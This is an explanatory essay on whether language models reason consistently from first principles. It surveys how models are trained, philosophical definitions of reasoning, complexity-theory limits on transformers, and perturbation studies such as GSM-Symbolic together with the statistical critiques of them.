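# Whether AI systems can reason consistently from first principles, and what would count as evidence of a breakthrough

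## What it means to ask whether an AI system reasons

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Since 2025 the best of these models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved research problems that had been open for decades, yet they sometimes fail questions that a child would get right. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the models have learned to draw conclusions by valid steps, while others think they complete patterns from their training text well enough that the result usually looks like a worked-out answer. The difference affects how far people can trust these systems, because one that works problems out should cope with a problem nobody has posed before, while one that relies on resemblance to its training text may fail there with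 no outward sign.

### How a language model produces text

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and the connections between the units carry numerical weights. Training changes the weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, the network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program shifts the weights a little so that the real next word gets a higher probability. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*: after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the words "deserved" and "expected" should come out likely and "grapes" very unlikely. After trillions of words of this the network predicts text of almost any sort well, mathematics and program code included. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are whole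 words or fragments of words.)

The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process on the longer text. A mechanism called attention lets the model use all the earlier tokens in each prediction, for instance to connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the product of this first stage a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Companies then turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies.

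Reasoning models go through one more stage, which grew out of a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers at Google showed a model a worked example, with the steps written out, before posing a new problem. The model then wrote out its own steps before answering, and its scores on word problems often rose sharply. Others soon got a large gain just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, as Mitchell recounts in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay from the GPT-4 period. The intermediate text is called chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the models that write it without being prompted to.

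Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how this training works, using DeepSeek R1 as their example. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, each consisting of intermediate text followed by an answer. The program checks the answers, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with correct answers more likely. Usually nobody checks the intermediate steps, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty steps earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

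Writing out intermediate steps can help a model for one fairly uncontroversial reason. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so it can store a partial result in the text and build on it. This makes possible some long step-by-step computations that do not fit into a single pass through the network. Whether models really use the text this way has to be tested by experiment, and the results are less clear than the text makes it appear.

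### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks whether a model reasons may want to know whether its answer is right, whether a valid process produced the answer, or whether that process can be relied on next time. A system can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview from July 2026, Mitchell retells the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner, and also when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was picking up unconscious signals in people's faces. His answers were right, and dependable under ordinary conditions, but he was not doing arithmetic. A tired accountant adding a long column by hand, by contrast, uses a valid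 method but gets unreliable results.

"Reasoning" is also an umbrella term. Mitchell's essay uses it to cover deduction, induction, analogy and common sense, among others. Four narrower notions matter most for the dispute.

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, if every train on this line stops at York and the 9:15 runs on this line, then the 9:15 stops at York. The inference would be just as valid if it were about boats and harbours instead of trains and stations.

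Causal inference means working out what produces what, and hence what would happen if somebody intervened. Mitchell's Yale Review essay describes a network that got this wrong when classifying photographs of skin lesions. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. The ruler helps to predict the diagnosis, but placing one beside a harmless mole would not make the mole malignant.

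First-principles reasoning means reaching a conclusion by valid steps from stated premises or rules, without relying on a remembered solution. An example is adding 27 and 15 in base eight, where a column carries at eight instead of ten. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one eight and four left over, so the right column is 4 and 1 carries. In the left column, 2 plus 1 plus the carried 1 is 4, so the answer is 44. Someone who follows the familiar base-ten pattern will answer 42.

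Consistency means giving correct and compatible answers to the same logical problem, however it is worded and however often it is asked. A model that says Anna is older than Ben should also say that Ben is younger than Anna. But *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that had learned "A is B" in training often failed to learn "B is A". Repeating a question also helps to diagnose errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares people with 25 language models, gave 49 human participants a second try at every question they had got wrong, to find out whether they had been guessing.

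Consistency does not imply first-principles reasoning. A pocket calculator is consistent about sums, and a good mathematician working from axioms is sometimes wrong.

### Process or result

Good output alone cannot settle whether a system reasons. The philosopher Ned Block gave the standard argument for this in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every possible exchange in a giant database. Its replies would be perfect, but nobody would want to say that it thinks. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not such machines, since they demonstrably produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's argument still holds, because it does not depend on how language models work.

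Philosophers who define reasoning by its process disagree about how strict the requirements are. Paul Boghossian holds that the reasoner must take the premises as justifying the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they fail this test, whatever experiments show about their mathematical ability. Nicholas Shea asks the more tractable question of whether a computation depends on the particular content it handles. The association from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat" works only for those words, whereas the rule that takes "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works for any P and Q. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require sentence-like internal representations and a rule that preserves truth. Buckner has defended a much lower bar, under which flexible judgements of similarity, like those animals make, can count as inference.

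Millière and Buckner conclude that the case for reasoning in language models is tenuous on the demanding accounts and increasingly good, at least in principle, on accounts that require only the right kind of computation. That seems fair, so part of the disagreement is over what "reasoning" means. The definition of first-principles reasoning given above is one of the less demanding ones, since it specifies a process and does not refer to beliefs.

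The contrast between result and process is a little less sharp in mathematics, because a proof is a result made of steps that readers can check without knowing how the author found them. A correct proof contains a valid derivation even if the author found it by some other means, whereas a correct number may be a lucky guess.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He called these names wishful mnemonics. He advised calling such a part "G0034" instead, to see whether one could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. "Chain of thought" and "reasoning model" are clear examples of wishful mnemonics. DeepSeek's developers highlighted an "aha" in the intermediate text of R1, as if the model had suddenly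 realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues respond that a person's "aha" marks a change of inner state, whereas the model's next pass differs only by one more token in the text. They prefer the neutral term "derivational trace" for such text.

McDermott's advice also applies to labels that imply a system doesn't reason, such as "retrieval" and "pattern matching", which people have also given to computations before knowing what they do.

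### Four explanations and what they predict

On the pattern completion hypothesis, a model produces an answer because it resembles the answers to similar problems in its training data. This hypothesis is stronger than parroting because it allows the model to blend and adapt what it has absorbed. On this account, the model should do well where training data is plentiful and badly where it is sparse. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that a transformer is in effect a fixed mapping from a bounded stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, so output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities, with no guarantee of logical consistency. Højer is right that there is no guarantee, but being a fixed mapping does not by itself show that a model isn't reasoning, since a network that ran a flawless procedure for addition would also be one.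 Millière and Buckner call the general mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a network only predicts tokens from the fact that developers train it to predict them.

A collection of narrow shortcuts is different, because each shortcut computes something real from the input but works only for a small set of cases. The best-studied example is a small transformer trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they flipped a square there, the network's next moves changed to match. This suggested that the network had learned the game, but later work found a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together produce a legal move most of the time. In *We Now Know How AI "Thinks"*, Christopher Mims extends the idea to today's AI models in general,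 describing them as working by an enormous number of rules of thumb, which is a large extrapolation from one board game.

Training may also produce general procedures. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment in which a transformer learned to trace variables through short programs. For example, one line might set *b* equal to *a*, and the next might set *c* equal to *b*. The transformer first learned shallow rules tied to particular content, and later a general mechanism that passes values along the chain regardless of the names and values involved. Shortcuts and procedures may therefore be stages of one process. This was again a small network on a formal task.

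The remaining possibility is that a system mixes reasoning with recall. Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that other parts of the network, which carry knowledge about the world, override it when the valid conclusion is unbelievable. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they like its conclusion. Experiments with edited problems also provide evidence of a mixture. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models given a problem with changed numbers, and not allowed to write a new chain of thought, still gave the original problem's answer about 30 per cent of the time. When they could write one, the figure fell, to below 20 per cent in most languages for the largest model. The paper concludes that the models mostly recompute. That may be right, but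 an answer that differs from the original may also be a mistake.

| Explanation | Reworded problem | Lengthened problem | Unfamiliar problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern completion | Accuracy drops as the wording moves away from common phrasings | Accuracy drops beyond the lengths common in training | Failure, often by giving the answer to the familiar version |
| Narrow shortcuts | The answer holds while the telltale cue stays and shifts when the cue does | Uneven errors wherever the rules clash or run out | Scattered results; one success tells little about the next case |
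| General procedures | No change | Success until working space runs out, apart from accumulating slips | Success once the model has the rules |
| Mixture | A small loss | Gradual decline, sooner for rare kinds of problem | Better than chance, worse than on the familiar version |

The column on length is the hardest to interpret. If a model applies a general procedure and gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will finish a thousand steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000). A steep fall in accuracy on long problems is therefore consistent with both general procedures and pattern completion. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to look at the kind of error and at how accuracy falls with length.

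The mixture hypothesis has the opposite weakness, since almost any result fits it. It becomes informative only when someone specifies the proportions of its components and the conditions under which one dominates.

Showing that a model did not derive an answer does not establish how it produced the answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) gave three leading models puzzles with altered clues from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out a language from a few translated sentences. The models gave answers that those clues could not support. They may have reproduced the published solutions from memory, applied patterns learned from better-documented languages, or both. The study did not test the models' extended-thinking modes.

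### Who holds which view

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is the best-known defender of a version of the pattern-completion view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he calls what reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to the former. He compares the intermediate text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words hardly matter. He argues that describing reasoning step by step is harder for a language model than guessing the solution, so it would be odd if the description came first and produced the solution. He thinks reasoning models have improved fastest at code and mathematics because programs can check the answers, which provides good training signals. He does not dispute the results, and said "We are in wondrous times" of the proof that an OpenAI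 model found in May 2026 for Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view of the same proof. He holds that the model was "reasoning like a human would", without outside software to check its steps. As evidence he points to the chain of thought, which he says the company released, though Quanta Magazine notes that what OpenAI released was a rewritten summary. He dismisses the most cited negative result, Apple's 2025 puzzle study, as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it.

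Mitchell's view falls between theirs, though it is closer to Kambhampati's on the mechanism. She grants that reasoning models work better than their predecessors, but adds that the text they write need not be faithful to what happens inside them. She worries about performance without competence, as when a student has memorised a textbook solution but cannot solve a slightly different problem. She says nobody outside can tell how many wrong paths the model went down on the unit distance proof or how it recognised the right one. Still, she considers bringing two unexpected ideas together creative. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of AI, wrote with Ernest Davis in 2025 that an Olympiad gold medal is something even very successful mathematicians might keep on their CVs for life, which praises the result but leaves open how it was reached.

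François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, would rather ask whether a system can adapt to situations it has never encountered. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his distinction between two kinds of abstraction, one that recognises similar patterns and one that finds the same rule under different appearances. He says deep learning is good at the first, but he has never claimed that AI is limited to it. In a January 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Chollet said that a system that passes the first ARC test shows some fluid intelligence, more than "pure memorized skill", though passing does not establish how close it comes to a human.

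Chollet's sharper statements have quickly become outdated. When he launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, in March 2026, he said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models were lost in such games because they rely on "memorization and retrieval". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of its model's low score to the harness, the software around a model in a test, which had not let the model keep its earlier reasoning. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor had reached 100 per cent by December with a special set-up. Chollet had said in advance that even a near-perfect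 score would not amount to human-level intelligence, since the games are tiny and last minutes. But models are no longer lost in these games, and the episode shows that a test's set-up can make a model seem to lack an ability it has.

Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, does not find the word "reasoning" very useful. His laboratory published results similar to the Apple study's. He wants an AI system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

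## What mathematics proves about the networks

Linzen's standard, that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, raises the question of which algorithms a transformer could carry out at all, however well it was trained. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its structure is rigid enough that theorists can study this question with proofs, without experiments. They have worked out fairly precisely what a transformer can compute in one pass and how much that changes when it can write text along the way.

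### A fixed number of layers

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token in the text, combines information across tokens through attention, and passes a new list for each token to the layer above. A layer processes all tokens at the same time, which is fast on chips that do many multiplications at once. But a result computed for one token can't be used for another until the next layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the network can do in sequence before it answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and runs through all of them once per token, whether the question is ten words long or a thousand.

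In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in the company's most advanced models was less than twice that of GPT-4, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). He was responding to reports that OpenAI was testing networks that run the same layers repeatedly.

To prove theorems about the network, theorists compare it with a Boolean circuit, a diagram of simple gates that each take in bits (0 or 1) and put out one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, which is a crude version of what a unit in a neural network does. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the time it takes if gates work in parallel wherever they can. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length,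 so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) argues that this approach suits transformers better than the older classification of languages by grammars, because a transformer computes in parallel at fixed depth instead of processing symbols one after another.

The most important class is TC⁰, which contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as *n* grows and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The size limit matters as much as the depth limit because, without it, a very shallow circuit could list every possible input next to its answer, much like Block's conversation machine. That list would double in length with every extra bit of input.

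*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that transformers can compute only functions in TC⁰ if they answer without writing out intermediate steps. The proof assumes that the network's numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is fairly realistic, since that logarithm is about 20 for a text of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallel design, because TC⁰ is roughly what enough parallel processors can compute in constant time. They expect similar restrictions on any design that companies can train at massive scale, though at least one recurrent design, which carries a memory from token to token, escapes the particular limit on tracking described below. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the TC⁰ limit holds even at levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

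### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups, then swaps two cups at a time, *n* times in all, and we have to work out where the ball ends up. If the ball starts at position 1 and the swaps are between positions 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, it moves to position 4, stays there, and then moves to position 5.

Following the ball like this takes *n* steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a long enough game has more swaps than any given network has layers. But two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and five cups have only 120 rearrangements. A network could therefore merge swap 1 with swap 2, swap 3 with swap 4 and so on, all at the same time, then keep merging the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Merging ten at a time would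 finish a thousand swaps in three rounds, but with the known methods the circuitry for each merger grows exponentially with the number of rearrangements it combines.

So a depth that grows with the logarithm of *n* is enough. The class NC¹ consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with logarithmic depth and polynomial size. It contains TC⁰, but no one knows whether it contains anything more.

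Constant depth is enough to track the ball with two cups, because its position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and threshold gates can count the swaps. Three or four cups need more elaborate counting, which still works at constant depth. No constant-depth method is known for five cups, and a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1989 is a strong reason to think none exists.

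Barrington showed that rearrangements of five cups can encode any computation in NC¹. The construction uses two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, whose combined result depends on which comes first. To compute "X and Y", one does *a* if X is true, does *b* if Y is true, then undoes *a* if it was done, and finally undoes *b* if it was done. If X is false, only *b* and its reversal remain, so the cups end up where they began. The same happens if Y is false. If both are true, the cups end up displaced, so the position of a ball under one of them shows whether "X and Y" is true. One extra fixed rearrangement turns a statement into its negation. With five cups, *a* and *b* can be chosen so that the final displacement moves every cup and can serve as *a* in a larger formula. With four or fewer, the cups always return to their starting positions after a few levels of nesting. Each level multiplies the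 number of moves by four, so a formula of logarithmic depth needs only polynomially many.

A transformer that could follow five cups through any number of swaps in one pass could evaluate any logical formula in a fixed number of layers, however deeply nested the formula. The cup problem is complete for NC¹, a class that includes evaluating logical formulas, so a constant-depth solution to it would give one for every problem in that class. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether two points in a maze connect is hard for NC¹, meaning at least as hard as the cup problem.

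The difficulty probably extends beyond a few contrived sequences. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives a version of it for average inputs, from an assumption slightly stronger than the usual one. Results of this kind rely on disguising any sequence of rearrangements as a random one. This is done by inserting a random rearrangement and then its reversal between each move and the next, and merging each of the two with the move beside it. Every move now looks random, but the outcome is the same apart from one last rearrangement that is easy to undo. So a circuit that did well on random sequences could also solve the contrived ones.

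### The conjecture underneath

The claim that transformers can't follow five cups in one pass rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody seems to have proved by late 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still states its limits on transformers "assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹". *OpenAI Math*, a catalogue of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 2026, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles indicates a proof that the two classes differ.

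A proof would have to show that every constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size fails, including those nobody has thought of. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) places the limit of current techniques at ACC⁰, a class whose gates can count only in cycles of a fixed length. By one measure, the remaining gap looks small. A threshold circuit of depth *d* needs slightly more than *n* wires to tell whether the number of 1s among *n* input bits is even. The known bound is on the order of *n* to the power 1 + 1/*c*^*d*, with *c* about 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form for every *c* above 1, on a problem like the cups, would settle the conjecture. As of August 2026, nobody had published any improvement on 2.41.

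Progress on neighbouring problems has not carried over either. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous statement about circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the field's most important result of the year. But he wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, because circuits restricted to algebra may be much weaker than ordinary ones. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he described the same obstacle to proving that P ≠ NP, a far more ambitious goal. Such a proof would have to show that every possible set of a neural network's weights fails, and nobody really knows why neural networks have the power they do.

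One version of the limit needs no conjecture. *LED* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, summarises the result that transformers that answer at once fall within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without threshold gates, if their precision stays constant as the input grows. Theorists have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits of polynomial size can't tell whether a count is even or odd, so they can't follow a ball under even two cups. Real models do run at constant precision, but the theorem concerns games that grow without end, and 16 bits are plenty for counting a few hundred swaps.

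### What writing steps down adds

If the model instead writes the ball's position after each swap, it can work out the next position from just the one it has written and the next swap on the list. This takes the same amount of work for the first swap as for the thousandth. The model has no more layers than before, but it runs through all of them again for every token, so a 96-layer network that writes a thousand tokens does about 96,000 layers of computation in sequence to reach its answer. If it can follow ten swaps in one pass, it needs to write only every tenth position.

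How much this adds depends on how many steps the transformer writes. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed logarithmic precision and a small change to how the network normalises its numbers. They proved that a transformer can then imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states by writing a number of steps proportional to the input length. The cup game is such a machine, with one state for each place the ball can be. With polynomially many steps, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that even at constant precision, about *T* written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve, as long as the list of numbers for each token grows with the logarithm of the input length.

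*LED* reports that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the model stays within the classes it belonged to without them. Twenty rounds of merging were enough for a million swaps because a round produces thousands of results at once, one for each pair, whereas a written token stores only one. With so few tokens, the model could write only polynomially many texts. A circuit of constant depth can try all of them in parallel, check whether every token in each is the one the model would have produced at that point, and read the answer off the text that passes.

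| Written steps | Precision | What the transformer can compute | Two cups | Five cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Constant | At most AC⁰ | No | No |
| None, or about log *n* | Logarithmic | At most TC⁰ | Yes | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About *n* | Logarithmic | Any machine with a fixed number of states, and more | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial in *n* | Logarithmic | Everything solvable in polynomial time | Yes | Yes |

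Each positive result is a proof that some setting of the weights performs the task. Theorists usually construct the weights by hand, without training.

### Steps that training moves inside the network

How training could find such weights is a separate and harder question, and most of what theorists have proved about it concerns small problems. One they often study is *k*-parity. The input is *n* bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret subset of *k* of them. This is the two-cup game, except that only some of the listed swaps count, and the learner has to find out which from examples.

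A network can easily represent the solution, but learning it from questions and answers alone is very hard. With 30 bits of which 16 count, there are about 145 million possible selections. A guess that gets 15 of the 16 right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so training has no small improvements to build on. 机器之心's *AI真能学会心算？* (2026), a Chinese report on the research described next, notes that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) of limited precision makes no real progress on this problem with polynomially many examples. If the examples also show intermediate products, even a one-layer transformer learns the task efficiently.

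Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, asked whether a network can keep this advantage without writing the products down. They arrange the intermediate products as a tree. The bottom level multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, the next level multiplies those products in pairs, and so on up to the answer, which takes four levels for 16 bits. Training starts with the whole tree written out as steps. The researchers then hide the bottom level, so that the network has to compute those products internally, and train until it succeeds. They repeat this level by level until only the question and answer remain. This takes four stages for 16 bits, whereas an earlier method that hid one token at a time needed *k* − 1 stages, which would be 15 here.

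Their theorem guarantees that a transformer with as many layers as the tree has levels learns *k*-parity this way with near certainty, from only slightly more than *n*² examples. That matches training with visible steps. In their experiment with 30 bits, 16 of them relevant, a four-layer transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy without writing any steps. Its error rose briefly each time a level disappeared, then fell again. The attention patterns showed the first layer pairing up input bits and the second pairing up the results, as the theory predicts.

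The proof requires the researchers to fix part of the network in advance, including gates that control which positions each layer can update, and to round the attention weights to whole numbers after every training step so that small errors don't spread from one stage to the next. They describe their analysis as the first theoretical one of this sort of training, although in January *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) had already examined hiding one level of the parity tree at a time.

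Huang and colleagues do not get around the depth limit. Their network needs a layer for each level of the tree, so the unwritten steps still have to fit into the layers, and 1,024 relevant bits would require ten. Parity is also one of the counting problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, and the theorem does not cover whether the same training would teach a network to follow five cups. The training also depends on somebody who already knows how to break the problem into levels and can supply correct intermediate products, and most problems that people bring to a language model do not come with such a tree.

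### From possible weights to an actual model

These results concern what some set of weights could compute and, in the parity case, what a particular training method finds. Experiments are still needed to determine what a given model does with a given question, because its weights may hold a general procedure, a set of shortcuts or a mixture of both.

The depth limits don't prove that transformers can't reason, though people sometimes cite them as proof. They apply to a network that must answer immediately, whereas reasoning models write out intermediate steps first. Plenty of first-principles reasoning also fits inside TC⁰, such as adding, multiplying or sorting numbers of any length, in base eight as well as base ten. And the limits describe how the required depth grows with the length of the problem, so they don't give the length at which a particular model must fail. Thirty swaps, for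 example, need only five rounds of merging. If a network with a hundred layers gets them wrong, the likely reason is that training never led it to merge swaps in pairs, and more layers might not help.

The theorems about transformers that write out intermediate steps don't show that real models can compute everything a computer can. They assume that the model can write as much text as the problem requires and makes no errors, whereas real models have a maximum text length and make errors that build up over long problems. Even under those assumptions, a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve only the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. More importantly, the fact that transformers can express an algorithm doesn't show that a particular model runs it reliably, just as the fact that almost any programming language can express every algorithm doesn't show that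 a particular program is correct.

The depth limits do affect how to interpret experiments in which the model must answer without writing anything first. Such a test measures both how much computation the model can do in one pass and whether it has the right procedure. The limit on computation may partly explain why models in the multilingual study mentioned earlier repeated the original problem's answer more often when they could not write a new chain of thought. A model that cannot recompute an answer in one pass could well fall back on one it remembers, even if it would have solved the problem correctly by writing out the steps.

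## Tests that reword or repeat a question

Experimenters can use a perturbation test to find out whether a model applies a procedure or relies on resemblance. They change the surface details of a problem, keep its logic, and compare the model's accuracy before and after. The change should make no difference if the model is applying a procedure.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, uses a question about a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. An hour-long call costs $31. Moving the phone from a phone booth to a hotel room doesn't change the answer, and raising the first rate to $0.70 changes it to $32 but leaves the steps the same. A model that has only stored the original question and answer will give $31 again. A model that relies on similarity to training problems may well get $32, since many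 of those problems have this form, but it should do worse as the numbers or phrasing become less usual. If a model uses a narrow shortcut, it should fail when an edit changes the feature the shortcut depends on. A model that applies a general procedure should keep getting the right answer, apart from occasional arithmetic slips.

*Measuring AI Reasoning*, a 2026 guide for researchers, defines memorisation as near-exact recall that typically survives only small changes of surface form. By that definition, a large drop in score after a small edit suggests recall. A stable score is weaker evidence against recall, because the model may have a general procedure or may have been trained on thousands of edited versions of the same problem. Apple put its templates online, so anyone can generate more of these versions.

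The test also needs a human control, because an edit can change the meaning of a question, add work, or make the text hard to read, and then a person would do worse too. The evidence is how much more the model's accuracy falls than that of people who can certainly do the problem. Most of the studies below did not test people.

### New names and new numbers

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 arithmetic word problems at primary-school level. By 2024 it was one of the most popular tests of language models, so copies of its questions may well have ended up in training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 of the questions and made 50 versions of this smaller test by changing the names and numbers. They ran 25 models on every version, from Google's smallest Gemma models to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, with eight worked examples before each question.

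Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their 50 scores on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87 per cent to an average of 79.1, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88 to 82.1. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0 to 94.9. Changing only the names lowered scores slightly, and changing the numbers lowered them more. Adding clauses that affect the answer lowered scores further, but it also made the problems longer. Scores also varied between versions, with more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary like this, although they tested no schoolchildren. They suggested that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

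The variation is weaker evidence than it looks. A solver with a constant 79 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 4 points on a 100-question test, and Gemma2-9B's was 3. Any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a careless pupil, would show a similar spread.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov in ICLR Blogposts, raises a related problem with the drop in scores from the original questions. Apple's significance test compared the new scores with the score on the original 100 questions and treated that score as exact, although it comes from a small sample. A model that can solve 90 per cent of such questions will usually score between 84 and 96 on a hundred of them. Gemma2-27B fell from 92 to 88.3, and both scores are well within that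 range. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant on these assumptions, but they did not think extensive significance testing would add much to the paper.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Apple had reported no significant increase. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight.

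Długosz and colleagues then tried to work out what was going wrong in each model. Microsoft's Phi-2 did worse on the new questions even when they reworded the worked examples, but the difference disappeared when they had it write a short Python program instead of doing the sums itself, so its trouble was apparently with arithmetic. Google's Gemma-2b recovered when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading before the solution, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was that the models were replicating patterns from training.

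The other twelve models may also have been affected, since 100 questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points reliably. The agreement between models in Apple's results adds little evidence, because all of them answered the same questions with the same larger numbers. Some small models of the period had probably memorised part of the test. The drop does not support a conclusion about language models in general, especially as GPT-4o showed no sign of it at the time.

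### A clause that makes no difference

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added irrelevant information. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

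On GSM-NoOp, a whole test of such questions, GPT-4o scored 63.1 per cent, down from 94.9 without the extra clauses. o1-preview fell from 92.7 to 77.4 and Phi-3-mini from 80.7 to 18.0. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question first, without the irrelevant clause, left the stronger models' scores about the same, though a few weaker models improved a lot. Sampling error cannot explain losses this large. Długosz and colleagues did not examine this part of the study.

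But people who write word problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a reader might assume that the questioner wants the small kiwis left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed mentions unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later month. One that failed mentions that the same bags held a different weight last season, which a solver might reasonably take into account.

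Accuracy on all 945 questions dropped almost as much as it had in Apple's study, but on the 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the rerun used the snapshot that was current when Apple published. Its weights had not changed, so better training cannot explain why the effect vanished.

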